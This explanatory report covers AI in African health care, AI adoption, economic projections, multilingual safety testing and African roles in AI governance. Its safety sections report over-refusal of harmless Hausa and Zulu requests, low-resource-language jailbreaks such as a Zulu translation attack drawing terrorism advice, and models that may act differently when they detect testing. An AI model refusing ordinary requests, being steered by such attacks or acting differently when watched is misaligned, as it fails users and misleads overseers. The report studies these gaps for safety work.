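Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Penda's AI Consult checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to read a red warning before they can continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared care with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed the notes found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used.

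Officers used an earlier version of the tool, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60 per cent of visits. The benefit grew after Penda made the tool run automatically and actively encouraged officers to use it. A public clinic that only bought the software might see a smaller effect.

Agweyu and colleagues ran a stricter test of the same tool in 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Reviewers again preferred the notes of officers who had AI. But treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

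The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, because few patients in primary care get seriously worse. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said it would take about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The same report describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a baby had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases could matter a great deal to a few families without changing the average result.

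Penda already had regular audits and computerised records, so AI may have had less to correct there than it would in an ordinary public clinic. But it might help less where staff have no time to read the warnings. The tool was mostly safe, but reviewers judged about 4 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Notes can also improve without the patient getting better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In early 2025, 21 community health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients, read feedback from an AI model and revised the plans if they wished. A doctor then examined each patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

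The health workers liked the feedback and changed what they would prescribe for 54 per cent of patients. University doctors, who saw only the written notes, preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI's feedback led the workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests and to add some unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They followed about a third of its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. The weaker business owners in Kenya may have had much the same difficulty choosing which advice to follow.

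This makes the fall in errors at Penda less convincing, since reviewers there also worked from notes. The Kano patients were often too ill for a community health worker to treat alone, so the AI may do better with simpler cases.

Developers have since released more capable models than any named in these trials (GPT-4, GPT-4o and, in Sierra Leone, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro). Newer models would probably give better advice, but they would not by themselves give a student a computer or make a tired officer ask the right questions.

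### Who is using AI

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the most widely quoted comparison of AI use between countries, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first three months of the year. The figures below for individual rich countries come from that report, and the African figures come from iAfrica's coverage of the same data.

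| Country or group | Used generative AI, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 42.2% |
| United States | 31.3% |
| Germany | 31.1% |
| Global North | 27.5% |
| Global South | 15.4% |
| Namibia and Botswana | about 15% |
| Egypt | 14.8% |
| Nigeria | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 8.7% |
| Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia | below 8% |

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous data from its own products, which it adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The estimate depends heavily on those adjustments in countries where most people go online by phone.

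Surveys can give much higher figures. In the Ipsos survey, 88 per cent of the Nigerians who answered online had used an AI tool in the past year. If only 36 per cent of Nigerians were online, the regional average, and 88 per cent of them used AI, users would make up about a third of the population, three times Microsoft's figure. But Ipsos asked about a whole year rather than three months, and its online sample probably overstates use. The true share of Nigerians using AI could be well above 10 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be close to 88.

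The gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025, according to Microsoft's report for the second half of that year, to 12.1 points by early 2026. But use grew almost as fast in the South (about 18 per cent) as in the North (about 20 per cent). The North's rate stayed at roughly 1.75 to 1.8 times the South's, so in relative terms poorer countries were not catching up but had hardly fallen further behind.

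Income and internet access explain only part of the difference in AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi, even after adjusting for both. In South Korea, use rose by 6.4 points in one quarter, and Microsoft attributes the growth in Asia partly to AI's better performance in Asian languages. Models that work better in Chichewa or Amharic might also increase use among people who are already online.

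### Why successful trials may not close the gap

Richer countries can use the same tools, and more of their people do. Suppose AI makes everyone who uses it 10 per cent more productive, and users are otherwise typical workers. On Microsoft's figures, output would rise by about 0.9 per cent in Kenya and 4.2 per cent in the United Kingdom. For the two countries to gain equally, AI would have to help each Kenyan user almost five times as much as each British one. Kenyans who use AI probably earn more than average, which would raise Kenya's figure somewhat, but the same may be true in Britain.

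British students can also benefit from AI tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Students who had help from an AI model solved 66 per cent of problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for those who had only human tutors. If both countries improve their schools by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same.

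Some gains also disappear when a whole country adopts a tool. If a car wash in Nakuru attracts more customers by selling cold drinks, some of those customers may come from the car wash down the road. This would count as a success in the trial even if the town as a whole earned no more. Running a tool nationally is also harder than running a trial. The schools in Benin City took part because they had computer labs, and even they had power cuts and internet failures.

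Better education takes years to raise incomes, and it does so only if graduates can find work that uses it, a problem Nigeria's technology minister raised at the United Nations town hall. Health gains may barely appear in income figures. If AI helps a clinic save a child, output per person doesn't rise that year, even though saving the child is more valuable than many things that do raise it.

### Two IMF projections

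In *The Global Impact of AI* (April 2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF used a model to estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access to technology would help poorer countries, but probably not enough to eliminate the difference.

The model's result depends on three assumptions about where AI raises productivity. It assumes that countries gain more if more of their economy is in industries exposed to AI, if they have the skills and infrastructure to use it, and if they can get the necessary data and chips. Low-income countries do badly on all three. If AI proves very useful to farmers, though, the model would understate the gains in a country like Ethiopia.

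A difference of that size need not change the income gap much. If AI added 4 per cent to output in the rich country from the earlier example and 2 per cent in the African one, the ratio between them would rise from 25 to about 25.5. If output per person then grew one percentage point a year faster in the African country than in the rich one, the ratio would return to 25 in two years. The effect would be larger if AI raised output more than economists expected in early 2025, which now looks quite likely.

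The other model is more worrying for African countries. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), Cristian Alonso and colleagues assumed that AI and robots are close substitutes for workers. Firms in rich countries pay higher wages, so they use more robots and gain more when robots improve. Investors then move money to rich countries, and output in poorer countries can fall for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, countries with many such workers could lose permanently, because their exports would sell for less.

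That conclusion depends on AI replacing workers rather than helping them. The evidence from South Africa's call centres doesn't yet fit the model, but the fall in freelance work on online marketplaces does. Cheap, capable robots would make the model's assumptions much more realistic for factories and farms.

### What would show that the gap is closing

If AI were helping an African country catch up, output per worker there would grow faster relative to rich countries than it did before AI spread. A rise in the price of copper could have the same effect in Zambia, so researchers would also need to find that growth was fastest in the industries and districts that adopted AI first. Governments could make AI's effect easier to measure by introducing AI tools in randomly chosen districts a year or two before the others, then comparing tax records and household incomes between the two groups.

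Comparisons of income between countries should look at national income as well as output. A foreign-owned company's profits in Kenya count towards the country's gross domestic product (GDP), but the part that belongs to foreign owners doesn't count towards its gross national income (GNI). If AI raised Kenya's GDP much more than its GNI, Kenyans would be producing more, but much of the gain would be going to foreign shareholders.

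Following the people in these trials for longer would also help. In a few years, the World Bank could check whether the students in Benin City who won the lottery were more likely to finish school and find work, and how much they earned. Penda's results suggest that a health ministry testing an AI assistant should enrol well over 100,000 patients, which a national programme could do. The AI itself would cost 4 cents per patient, but checking how the patients fared would cost much more.

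## Do safety tests done abroad hold in African languages and institutions?

The trials in Nairobi and Kano tested AI on African patients, but companies and governments do most safety testing elsewhere and in English. The results hold fairly well in African languages for the best commercial models of 2026, but poorly for many of the small models that people can download and run themselves, which are often the only ones a developer in Kampala or Dakar can afford. Testing a model alone also can't show what happens after a ministry or hospital starts to rely on it.

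### How a safety test works

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot would help a swindler. Its testers write several hundred requests that a swindler might make, and about as many harmless ones on the same subject, such as how to spot a scam. They put every request to the chatbot, and graders decide whether each answer refuses or helps. Because there are thousands of answers, the grader is often another AI model, and people check only a sample. The testers count how often the chatbot refused the harmful requests and how often it refused the harmless ones. They need both figures because a chatbot that refused everything would be safe but useless. The company then uses the results to decide whether to release the chatbot.

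Many companies also use a guardrail model, a separate filter that blocks requests it classifies as unsafe. Testers can check the filter with the same requests.

Safety testers who translate their requests from English may leave out the frauds that people in Kenya or Ghana face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. An AI grader that reads Hausa poorly may mistake nonsense for a refusal. Testers also tend to assume that users write in standard language and will notice odd answers.

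Safety tests done abroad also rest on assumptions about what help is available. A chatbot that gives a suicidal person the number of a crisis line will probably score well, but the advice is useless in a country that has no such line.

Some weaknesses of safety tests apply everywhere. According to the panel, the companies that build the most capable models largely design the tests and decide what to show governments. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

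### Hausa and Yoruba

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, before tuning, a model refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa. This refusal rate was a misleading measure of safety, because the model often had not engaged with the Hausa at all. An AI judge rated 96.2 per cent of the refusals as low quality and only 0.4 per cent as high quality. The model also failed to help with 74.4 per cent of the harmless requests.

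*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that two versions of Meta's Llama and a model called Aya 101 refused a good share of harmful requests in English but none in Yoruba. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The researchers warn that some models did little harm in Yoruba only because they could not understand it.

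A model that barely understands a Nigerian language can therefore score 100 per cent on refusals in one study and zero in another, depending partly on how the graders count a muddled answer. A Nigerian regulator can't tell from either score whether the model is safe. The Yoruba researchers recommend reporting how well a model understood the requests alongside how often it refused them, and conclude that AI judges can't yet replace native speakers.

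The models named in the Yoruba study came out in 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since released better ones. One of those older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, already understood Yoruba and resisted misuse in it, so understanding a language better doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous.

### Newer models in ten languages

In *AfriGuard* (2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues, including Samuel Segun and Jonas Kgomo, tested much newer models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They had an AI model, Grok 3, write scenarios set in particular African countries, and three people from each country checked that the scenarios were realistic. For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two harmful and two harmless requests in English. Native speakers labelled the requests as safe or unsafe, Google's translation service translated them into the African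 languages, and reviewers corrected the translations. The resulting test had about 1,000 requests in each language.

The team then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol score 2,500 answers from each of ten models, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how well they handled danger and how good their language was. In the names below, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

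| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

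The safety gap has almost closed for GPT-5.6 Luna, at about 2 points, and is about 5 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, has a gap of 44 points, but newer models can also have large gaps. Qwen3.5 4B, released in 2026, has a gap of 42 points. It scores slightly higher than Llama on safety in English, so testing it only in English would not reveal the problem.

Many of the bad answers were what Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance", where the model failed to help with the harmful request only because its answer was broken or incomplete. Such a model could become more dangerous as its language skills improve, unless its developers also train it to refuse properly.

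One weakness of the results is that an OpenAI model was the judge and another OpenAI model scored highest. The researchers had people check a sample of the judgements, and chose the judge partly because other candidates refused to process the unsafe requests. All the requests began as English text, so they may be tidier than what a student in Dakar would type. The scores are also averages over ten languages, so they don't show whether a model does well in Swahili but badly in Wolof.

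Guardrail models did much worse than the best chatbots. Each model's score falls when it misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. Nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53.1 or less in the African languages. Random guessing would score around 50, because about half of the requests were harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while most of the others blocked too many harmless ones. Repeatedly blocking a Zulu speaker's ordinary questions makes the service worse without making the speaker safer.

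The models also had trouble identifying what kind of harm a request involved. None reached 60 on this task, even in English, so language is only part of the problem. Two of the categories they most often got wrong covered systemic and ethical risks. The test's design may partly explain the low scores, since a request can involve several kinds of harm and the human labellers had to pick the most obvious one.

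Developers can fix some of this with little computing power. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter filter that was competitive with models up to 30 times its size. They also trained a small chatbot, Tiny Aya Earth, on examples of good answers and refusals, which raised its score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in the African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. The same training helped another model less and made it worse at naming the type of harm, so developers need to retest models after training them.

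These results complicate the case for AI sovereignty. Small open models can free an African company from foreign suppliers, but they have the largest safety gaps in African languages. A company in Accra that switches from a foreign commercial model to a small open one on its own computer gains control but may lose much of the safety protection in Twi. It would need to pay for its own safety training or share the cost with others who use Twi.

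The gaps also matter outside Africa. People all over the world can use the same model, so a safeguard against serious misuse that fails in one language puts people everywhere at risk. Even a company with few Hausa-speaking customers has a reason to test in Hausa.

### How antibiotics became insecticides

The best-known example of a language failure comes from the UN panel's preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a machine translated "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" as "You have been given intravenous insecticides". Orembo cited it later that month as the kind of failure that tests of frontier models rarely cover.

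The panel's source was *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Google Translate, an ordinary translation tool rather than a frontier model, to translate 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya. Half came from World Health Organization documents and half from discharge notes that a Boston hospital gave patients. Native speakers judged each translation, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their work.

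Google Translate made the insecticide error consistently, and in one case the translation would have told a patient to go home and take insecticide by mouth. In Amharic, it left the drug name amoxicillin out of a dosage instruction and turned a plan to "wean down" a medication into a plan to cut off breasts. Overall, 46.6 per cent of discharge note translations failed to preserve the meaning, compared with 38.5 per cent of translations of general health information.

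Those percentages don't show how often Google Translate fails in a hospital. To find examples of many kinds of error, Nigatu and colleagues translated sentences into the target language and back, and made sure to include some that came back badly changed. They also favoured sentences with medical terms. The study documents dangerous translations but no cases of patients harmed by them.

This failure may be more dangerous in an American hospital than in an Ethiopian one. A nurse in Mekelle, the capital of Ethiopia's Tigray region, will probably speak Tigrinya and notice that something is wrong, while a doctor in Boston with an Eritrean patient can't read the translation. In Ethiopia, the risk is greater for someone who looks up foreign health advice with no nurse to ask.

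Nigatu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the errors without changing Google Translate. They had an AI model rephrase the English first and, separately, they translated through Arabic, which is related to Tigrinya and which the tool handles much better. Both methods removed some errors, but "antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide". The tool seemed to have no correct Tigrinya word for "antibiotics", and the researchers suggest collecting medical dictionaries to fill such gaps.

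Gemini has made similar mistakes in other languages, according to *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026). It translated a Dinka phrase about a patient's history of diabetes as "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" It also reversed the meaning of a Kanuri sentence about a shipment of ventilators. People speak Dinka in South Sudan and Kanuri around Lake Chad. Both languages have far less digital text than Swahili or Amharic, so these failures don't show how well a current model translates the larger languages.

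The panel concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes use in a language unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for that language. This is a sensible rule for a hospital, and the translation errors support it. The panel also cites a review by Okafor (2025), in *Multilingual NLP for African Healthcare*, which describes continuing problems in adapting language tools to medicine. The panel's reference list gives that review twice, once with a different title and authors. The insecticide example does match its source.

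The panel's statement that performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "are not narrowing" has less support. The panel cites two surveys of research on bias and a list of research questions, none of which obviously compares the same languages over several years. The AfriGuard results, published three months later, suggest that the best commercial models have greatly narrowed the gap in safety. A larger gap remains in the quality of their language. Gemini 3.6 Flash is still 24 points worse in African languages, which could matter more to a patient than how well it refuses to help with a scam.

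### Kenya and the joint tests

In February 2025, national AI safety institutes also ran a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, to explore "if and how" results change with the language of the test (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Kenya took part, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France and South Korea (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

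Kenya was the only African participant. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found in August 2025 that no African country had an AI safety institute, so Kenya must have taken part through another public body. Unlike most of the other participants, Kenya can contribute people who can tell whether an answer in Swahili is a clear refusal, a useful reply or nonsense.

Kenya also joined the network's third exercise, which tested AI agents that use software and carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Kenyan testers are well suited to testing for fraud because they know how local criminals exploit mobile money. An agent that can send payments could do far more damage than a chatbot that only writes a convincing message.

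These exercises are meant to help testers agree on better methods, so they don't certify that a product is safe. A Kenyan hospital can't use them to choose a chatbot. It would need results on medical questions in Swahili for the model it plans to buy, and that model may change after the test. A public body could start with the 982 Swahili requests in the AfriGuard test set, although they cover harmful requests rather than medical accuracy.

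### The same disclosure in two countries

Orembo argues that disclosure needs courts, regulators and journalists to act on it, which would be true even if every model worked perfectly in Swahili. She adds that safety rules assume things such as reliable electricity and formal jobs that leave records, which people rarely think of as safety measures.

In a hypothetical case, two countries each have 100,000 poor families entitled to a cash grant. Both governments buy the same AI system to check applications, and it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of these families, or 5,000 in each country. The supplier publishes the error rate in both countries.

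In one country, a newspaper reports the figure, the regulator orders a review, and 4,000 families get their grants back on appeal. In the other, nobody with any power reads the supplier's report and there is no appeal, so all 5,000 families go without. The same mistakes by the same model do five times as much lasting harm in the second country.

The example supports Orembo's main point, though disclosure can sometimes work without strong courts or a free press. If a foreign donor pays for the grants, it could see the error rate and withhold money until the government creates an appeals office. A minister who fears angry voters might also act. African institutions also vary. Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former content moderators to pursue a case against Meta, one of the world's richest companies.

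Some rich countries also lack institutions that can act on what companies disclose. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A European regulator may be no better able than one in Lusaka to judge a long technical report, although a European family that lost a grant would usually have somewhere to appeal.

### Whether weak institutions are AI's problem

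Someone could reply that the second country's real problem is its government. No model test can create a court or protect a journalist. On this view, calling the result an AI safety failure excuses the government and gives engineers a job they can't do.

The reply is right about who has to create the appeals office, but that doesn't mean testing matters less in a country with weak institutions. Suppose better testing leads the supplier to halve the error rate. If appeals succeed as often as before, the number of families who wrongly go without falls from 1,000 to 500 in the first country and from 5,000 to 2,500 in the second. The same improvement helps five times as many families in the second country, where they can't appeal. An appeals office that corrected half the mistakes would help just as many families there, and it would also help people whom officials had rejected without using AI.

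Testers can also include the institution in the test. The UN panel recommends evaluating the whole system that people will use, including the model, the tools connected to it, the surroundings and the users. For the grants, testers could submit applications for 500 families they know are entitled, some in a minority language and some from people without payslips. They would then follow each case through refusal and appeal and count how many families were paid. If few won their appeals, the government would learn before the launch that its own office was failing, as well as the software.

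Real programmes suggest that the benefits of AI depend heavily on what happens after it makes a decision. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel credits the benefit partly to an existing care network that ensured patients got treatment. In a district with no eye clinic, the same software would mostly identify people who were losing their sight but had nowhere nearby to be treated.

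Testing the whole system takes more work than testing the model alone. A company can test a model once and use the result in many countries, but a grants office in Zambia would need its own test, and another when its rules or software changed. African governments have few people who can run such tests. Kenya's Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox for trying out new AI applications under supervision, but Orembo says the country still needs more technical capacity to test imported models.

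Suppliers could avoid the problem by refusing to sell to governments with weak institutions, but then families might wait longer for grants they badly need. A government could instead write the remedy into the contract and pay the supplier in full only after a trial shows that wrongly rejected families get their money.

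## What African participation has changed in global AI safety, and what is proposed

Foreign institutes are unlikely to test AI in a grants office in Zambia, so many African researchers want Africans to help decide what global AI safety bodies test, and some want an African testing institute. Africans have gained a fair number of seats in global bodies, but it is much harder to show what those seats have changed.

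### Three arguments for including Africans

The first argument is that, in fairness, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. A teacher in Kano, for example, will be affected by models that companies in California and Hangzhou build under other governments' rules. This argument would hold even if Africans wanted the same rules as everyone else. It depends on evidence that African delegates represent somebody, not on proof that they improve the rules. That evidence would include who chose them, whom they consulted, and whether they could vote or only speak.

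Others argue that local knowledge reveals risks that outsiders miss. The evidence is mixed, because outsiders can find some failures when they look for them. Native speakers had to check the Tigrinya translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. But Wiaterek and colleagues also cite a case in which a team at Brown University in the United States used Google Translate to discover that OpenAI's GPT-4 would give advice on terrorism to someone who asked in Zulu.

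Testers can't easily find failures that nobody has recorded. Chinasa Okolo, a policy specialist at the UN's technology office, told a roundtable in February 2026 that searching a database of AI incidents for "Africa" returned entries about African Americans. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), she also described automated grading systems in African universities that had put students at a disadvantage, which a tester in London relying on the database would not learn about.

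The third, practical argument is that countries will ignore rules they had no part in writing. The best evidence would come from comparing how well countries follow rules they helped write with how well they follow rules they didn't. In one discouraging example, African governments wrote the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection themselves and adopted it in 2014, but took until 2023 to reach the 15 ratifications it needed to come into force.

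African consent also matters much less for rules about building AI than for rules about using it. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, noted in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries. If the United States and China enforced a limit on training, it would work whether or not Gabon had signed it. But a rule against supplying AI weapons to armed groups could fail in any country that didn't enforce it.

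### Who has taken part

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and all three signed the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit the following May. More African governments signed the Paris statement in February 2025, including South Africa, Morocco and Senegal, and so did the African Union (AU) Commission. But Britain refused to sign it, as did the United States, the government with the most influence over frontier AI companies.

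Representatives of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also advised on the International AI Safety Report of 2025, a review of the scientific evidence, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. Those three countries are home to about a fifth of Africa's people, and their representatives have no obvious authority to speak for other African countries, such as Chad or Angola.

Kenya has gone further than any other African country. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists it as the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, has represented the country there. Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that Africa was excluded from the network. That was too strong, since Kenya was a member, but it was true of the other 53 African countries.

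The 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, so its African members, who include Microsoft's Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, don't speak for their governments. Okolo told the February roundtable that African representation on the panel was stronger than expected. But the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, come from Canada and the Philippines, and the Global Dialogue's co-chairs came from Estonia and El Salvador.

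At the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, a South African delegate demanded rules that reflect the realities of developing countries, Orembo reported. Delegates from Pakistan and Costa Rica complained about who writes safety standards and where the evidence comes from. Civil society could contribute in writing, and the Global Center on AI Governance asked in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* that Africans be recognized as innovators and producers of data, and the continent as a source of the minerals that AI depends on.

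Africans also received eight seats on another new body that July, the AI for Good Global Commission, with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda as co-chair (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*). A co-chair can usually influence what a body discusses, so this position may prove more useful than a signature on a declaration.

### Texts, tests and budgets

Orembo's account of Geneva gives the speeches but doesn't connect any of them to a change in wording. Showing that a delegate changed a text would require comparing the drafts from before and after the delegate spoke. A few other cases come closer to showing African influence on a text, a test or a budget.

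The clearest change is that the safety institutes' joint testing exercise of February 2025 included Swahili among its ten languages, very probably because Kenya was there to help check the answers. The change is modest but real, since testers learned something about Swahili that they could not have learned from an English test.

The UN panel's preliminary report also used African evidence, giving the mistranslated antibiotics as an example. But any panel member could have found the published research behind that example, so its inclusion may have had nothing to do with having African members on the panel.

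The budget case is the British and Canadian programme paying for the University of Cape Town's computing cluster. Jonathan Shock, who directs the university's AI initiative, told the February roundtable that researchers at other African universities could share it. This could change who can test large models. But foreign donors made the decision to fund the cluster, and they funded it for AI research in general, so safety researchers will have to compete for time on it. President Ramaphosa's request for a scientific mechanism at BRICS could become another budget case if the other members agree to pay for one.

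The International AI Safety Report has in turn influenced writing on AI risk in Africa. Segun and his co-authors organised their account of African risks under the report's three headings: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Systemic risk was broad enough for them to include call-centre jobs, water shortages and the 15,000 tons of electronic waste that they say the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra receives. If the African advisers asked for such a broad category, that would be a more important contribution than anything an African delegate is known to have said in Geneva.

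### The plan of August 2025

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which has 25 authors, proposes rules based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system, and an annual AU forum on safety and security. It addresses these proposals to governments, private funders and educational institutions.

Rules based on human rights would give people ways to hold the users of AI to account and would involve affected communities in deciding how to use it. Governments could build on existing laws. Segun and his co-authors count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, but they admit that enforcement is often weak. Adding another principle would not provide more inspectors for a regulator in a country such as Malawi.

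They suggest educating the public through free online courses, school lessons and campaigns to help people recognise fakes. This is probably the easiest part of the plan to begin. At the February roundtable, Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance presented a survey in which 75 per cent of South Africans knew very little about AI. Education may make people harder to fool with a cloned voice, but it will not get a market trader a loan, even if she learns how credit scoring works.

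The early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time on social media, messaging services and radio. Segun and his co-authors also want standard tests in at least 25 African languages to check how well such systems work. Azime and colleagues, including Segun, have since produced a safety test in ten languages, so researchers can make progress on testing before anyone sets up an institute.

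Monitoring messages is more dangerous than the plan acknowledges, because a system that finds false rumours in private chats can also find people organising a protest. The plan warns about surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and its human rights rules should prevent such abuse, but it doesn't specify who would run the warning system or who could search its records. Limiting the system to public posts and broadcasts would be safer, even though much false information in African elections spreads on WhatsApp.

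The forum would meet every year for at least ten years. It would publish an annual report on AI safety in Africa, draft model laws and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all the AU's members. Joint negotiation is the most promising of these, because a company that can ignore Togo's request for test results in Ewe would find it harder to refuse the same request from every government on the continent.

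The plan gives no budget, staff size or host for the institute, and no order for carrying out its five proposals. An official who could afford only one would have no guidance on which to choose.

### What the 26.8 per cent measures

The plan's best-known figure is that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any activity on AI "safety, accuracy or reliability". The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assessed 138 countries in 19 areas. Africa's average score for safety, accuracy and reliability was the lowest of any region. Several people who wrote the plan also worked on the index.

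Researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks such as laws and strategies, government actions, and work by groups outside government. Of the 41 African countries assessed, 11 (26.8 per cent) had at least one kind, and only Kenya had all three.

This is a low bar, because a country could meet it through a charity's work alone, with no government activity. Even Kenya's evidence includes a passage in its Digital Masterplan that only calls for a future AI strategy to ensure safe systems. So the 11 countries may be doing less than the word "activity" suggests.

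The figure could also be too low for today, because the researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023. South Africa published its draft AI policy framework, with a section on safety and security, in 2024. Iluobe and Selvan, who studied later strategies, rated safety as prominent in Nigeria's and Morocco's. The index also left out 13 African countries. If none of these had any activity, the share for the whole continent would be 20 per cent, and if all did, 44 per cent. The figure is a reasonable baseline for measuring progress since 2023, but it is too old to describe Africa in late 2026.

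### One institute or many

Segun and his co-authors want a single institute for the continent, which would test African models, study regional risks and try to get enough computing power to test frontier models too. Orembo also prefers a regional institute, run through the AU, because few of the 54 countries could build a sophisticated one of their own. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest a regional task force that would help countries set up their own smaller units. As those units improved, the task force would become a place for them to share lessons.

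None of them estimates what this would cost, but an invented example shows how much the designs differ. Suppose each specialist costs $150,000 a year, including computing and travel, and an institute working alone needs at least 20. A regional institute would need 60, because it has more languages and countries to cover. In the mixed design, a regional centre has 40 specialists and every country has three of its own.

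| Design | Specialists | Cost per year | Average per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 national institutes | 1,080 | $162 million | $3 million |
| One regional institute | 60 | $9 million | $0.17 million |
| Regional centre with national units | 202 | $30.3 million | $0.56 million |

Staff would be harder to find than money. African countries would struggle to recruit a thousand people who can test advanced AI, because companies and foreign institutes also want them and can usually pay more. A regional institute could start with people who already work at places such as the ILINA Program, but it might also hire away a ministry's only specialist.

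However, most systems that harm people need local testing. Sixty people in Addis Ababa or Kigali can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Hausa, but they can't follow 500 families through a grants office in Zambia and then do the same in Malawi and Niger. The mixed design suits this work better because the regional centre can test the model once and the national units can test how each ministry uses it.

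Companies decide who gets access to their unreleased models. An AU institute would have more bargaining power than a small country because it would represent more than a billion potential customers. But companies would also want to know that their models were safe from theft. Segun and his co-authors mention reports from 2020 that Chinese hackers had spied on the AU's headquarters through its security cameras, which China denied. An AU institute would need much better security than that before a company trusted it. In the meantime, it could test released models without special access, as Azime and colleagues did.

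Neither a national nor a regional institute is clearly more independent. A national institute may have to criticise the ministry that pays its staff. A regional one is further from any single ministry, but if member states must approve its reports, a government can delay those that reflect badly on it. An institute could avoid some of these problems by working from a university and publishing its results without government approval. Some existing institutes abroad are independent of government and could serve as models.

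Countries have acted without waiting for a continent-wide decision. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). Ethiopia has had an AI institute since 2020, although the article's headline called Rwanda the first African country with a dedicated AI institution. Thigo criticised governments that try to outdo each other, telling the February roundtable, "Stop competing."

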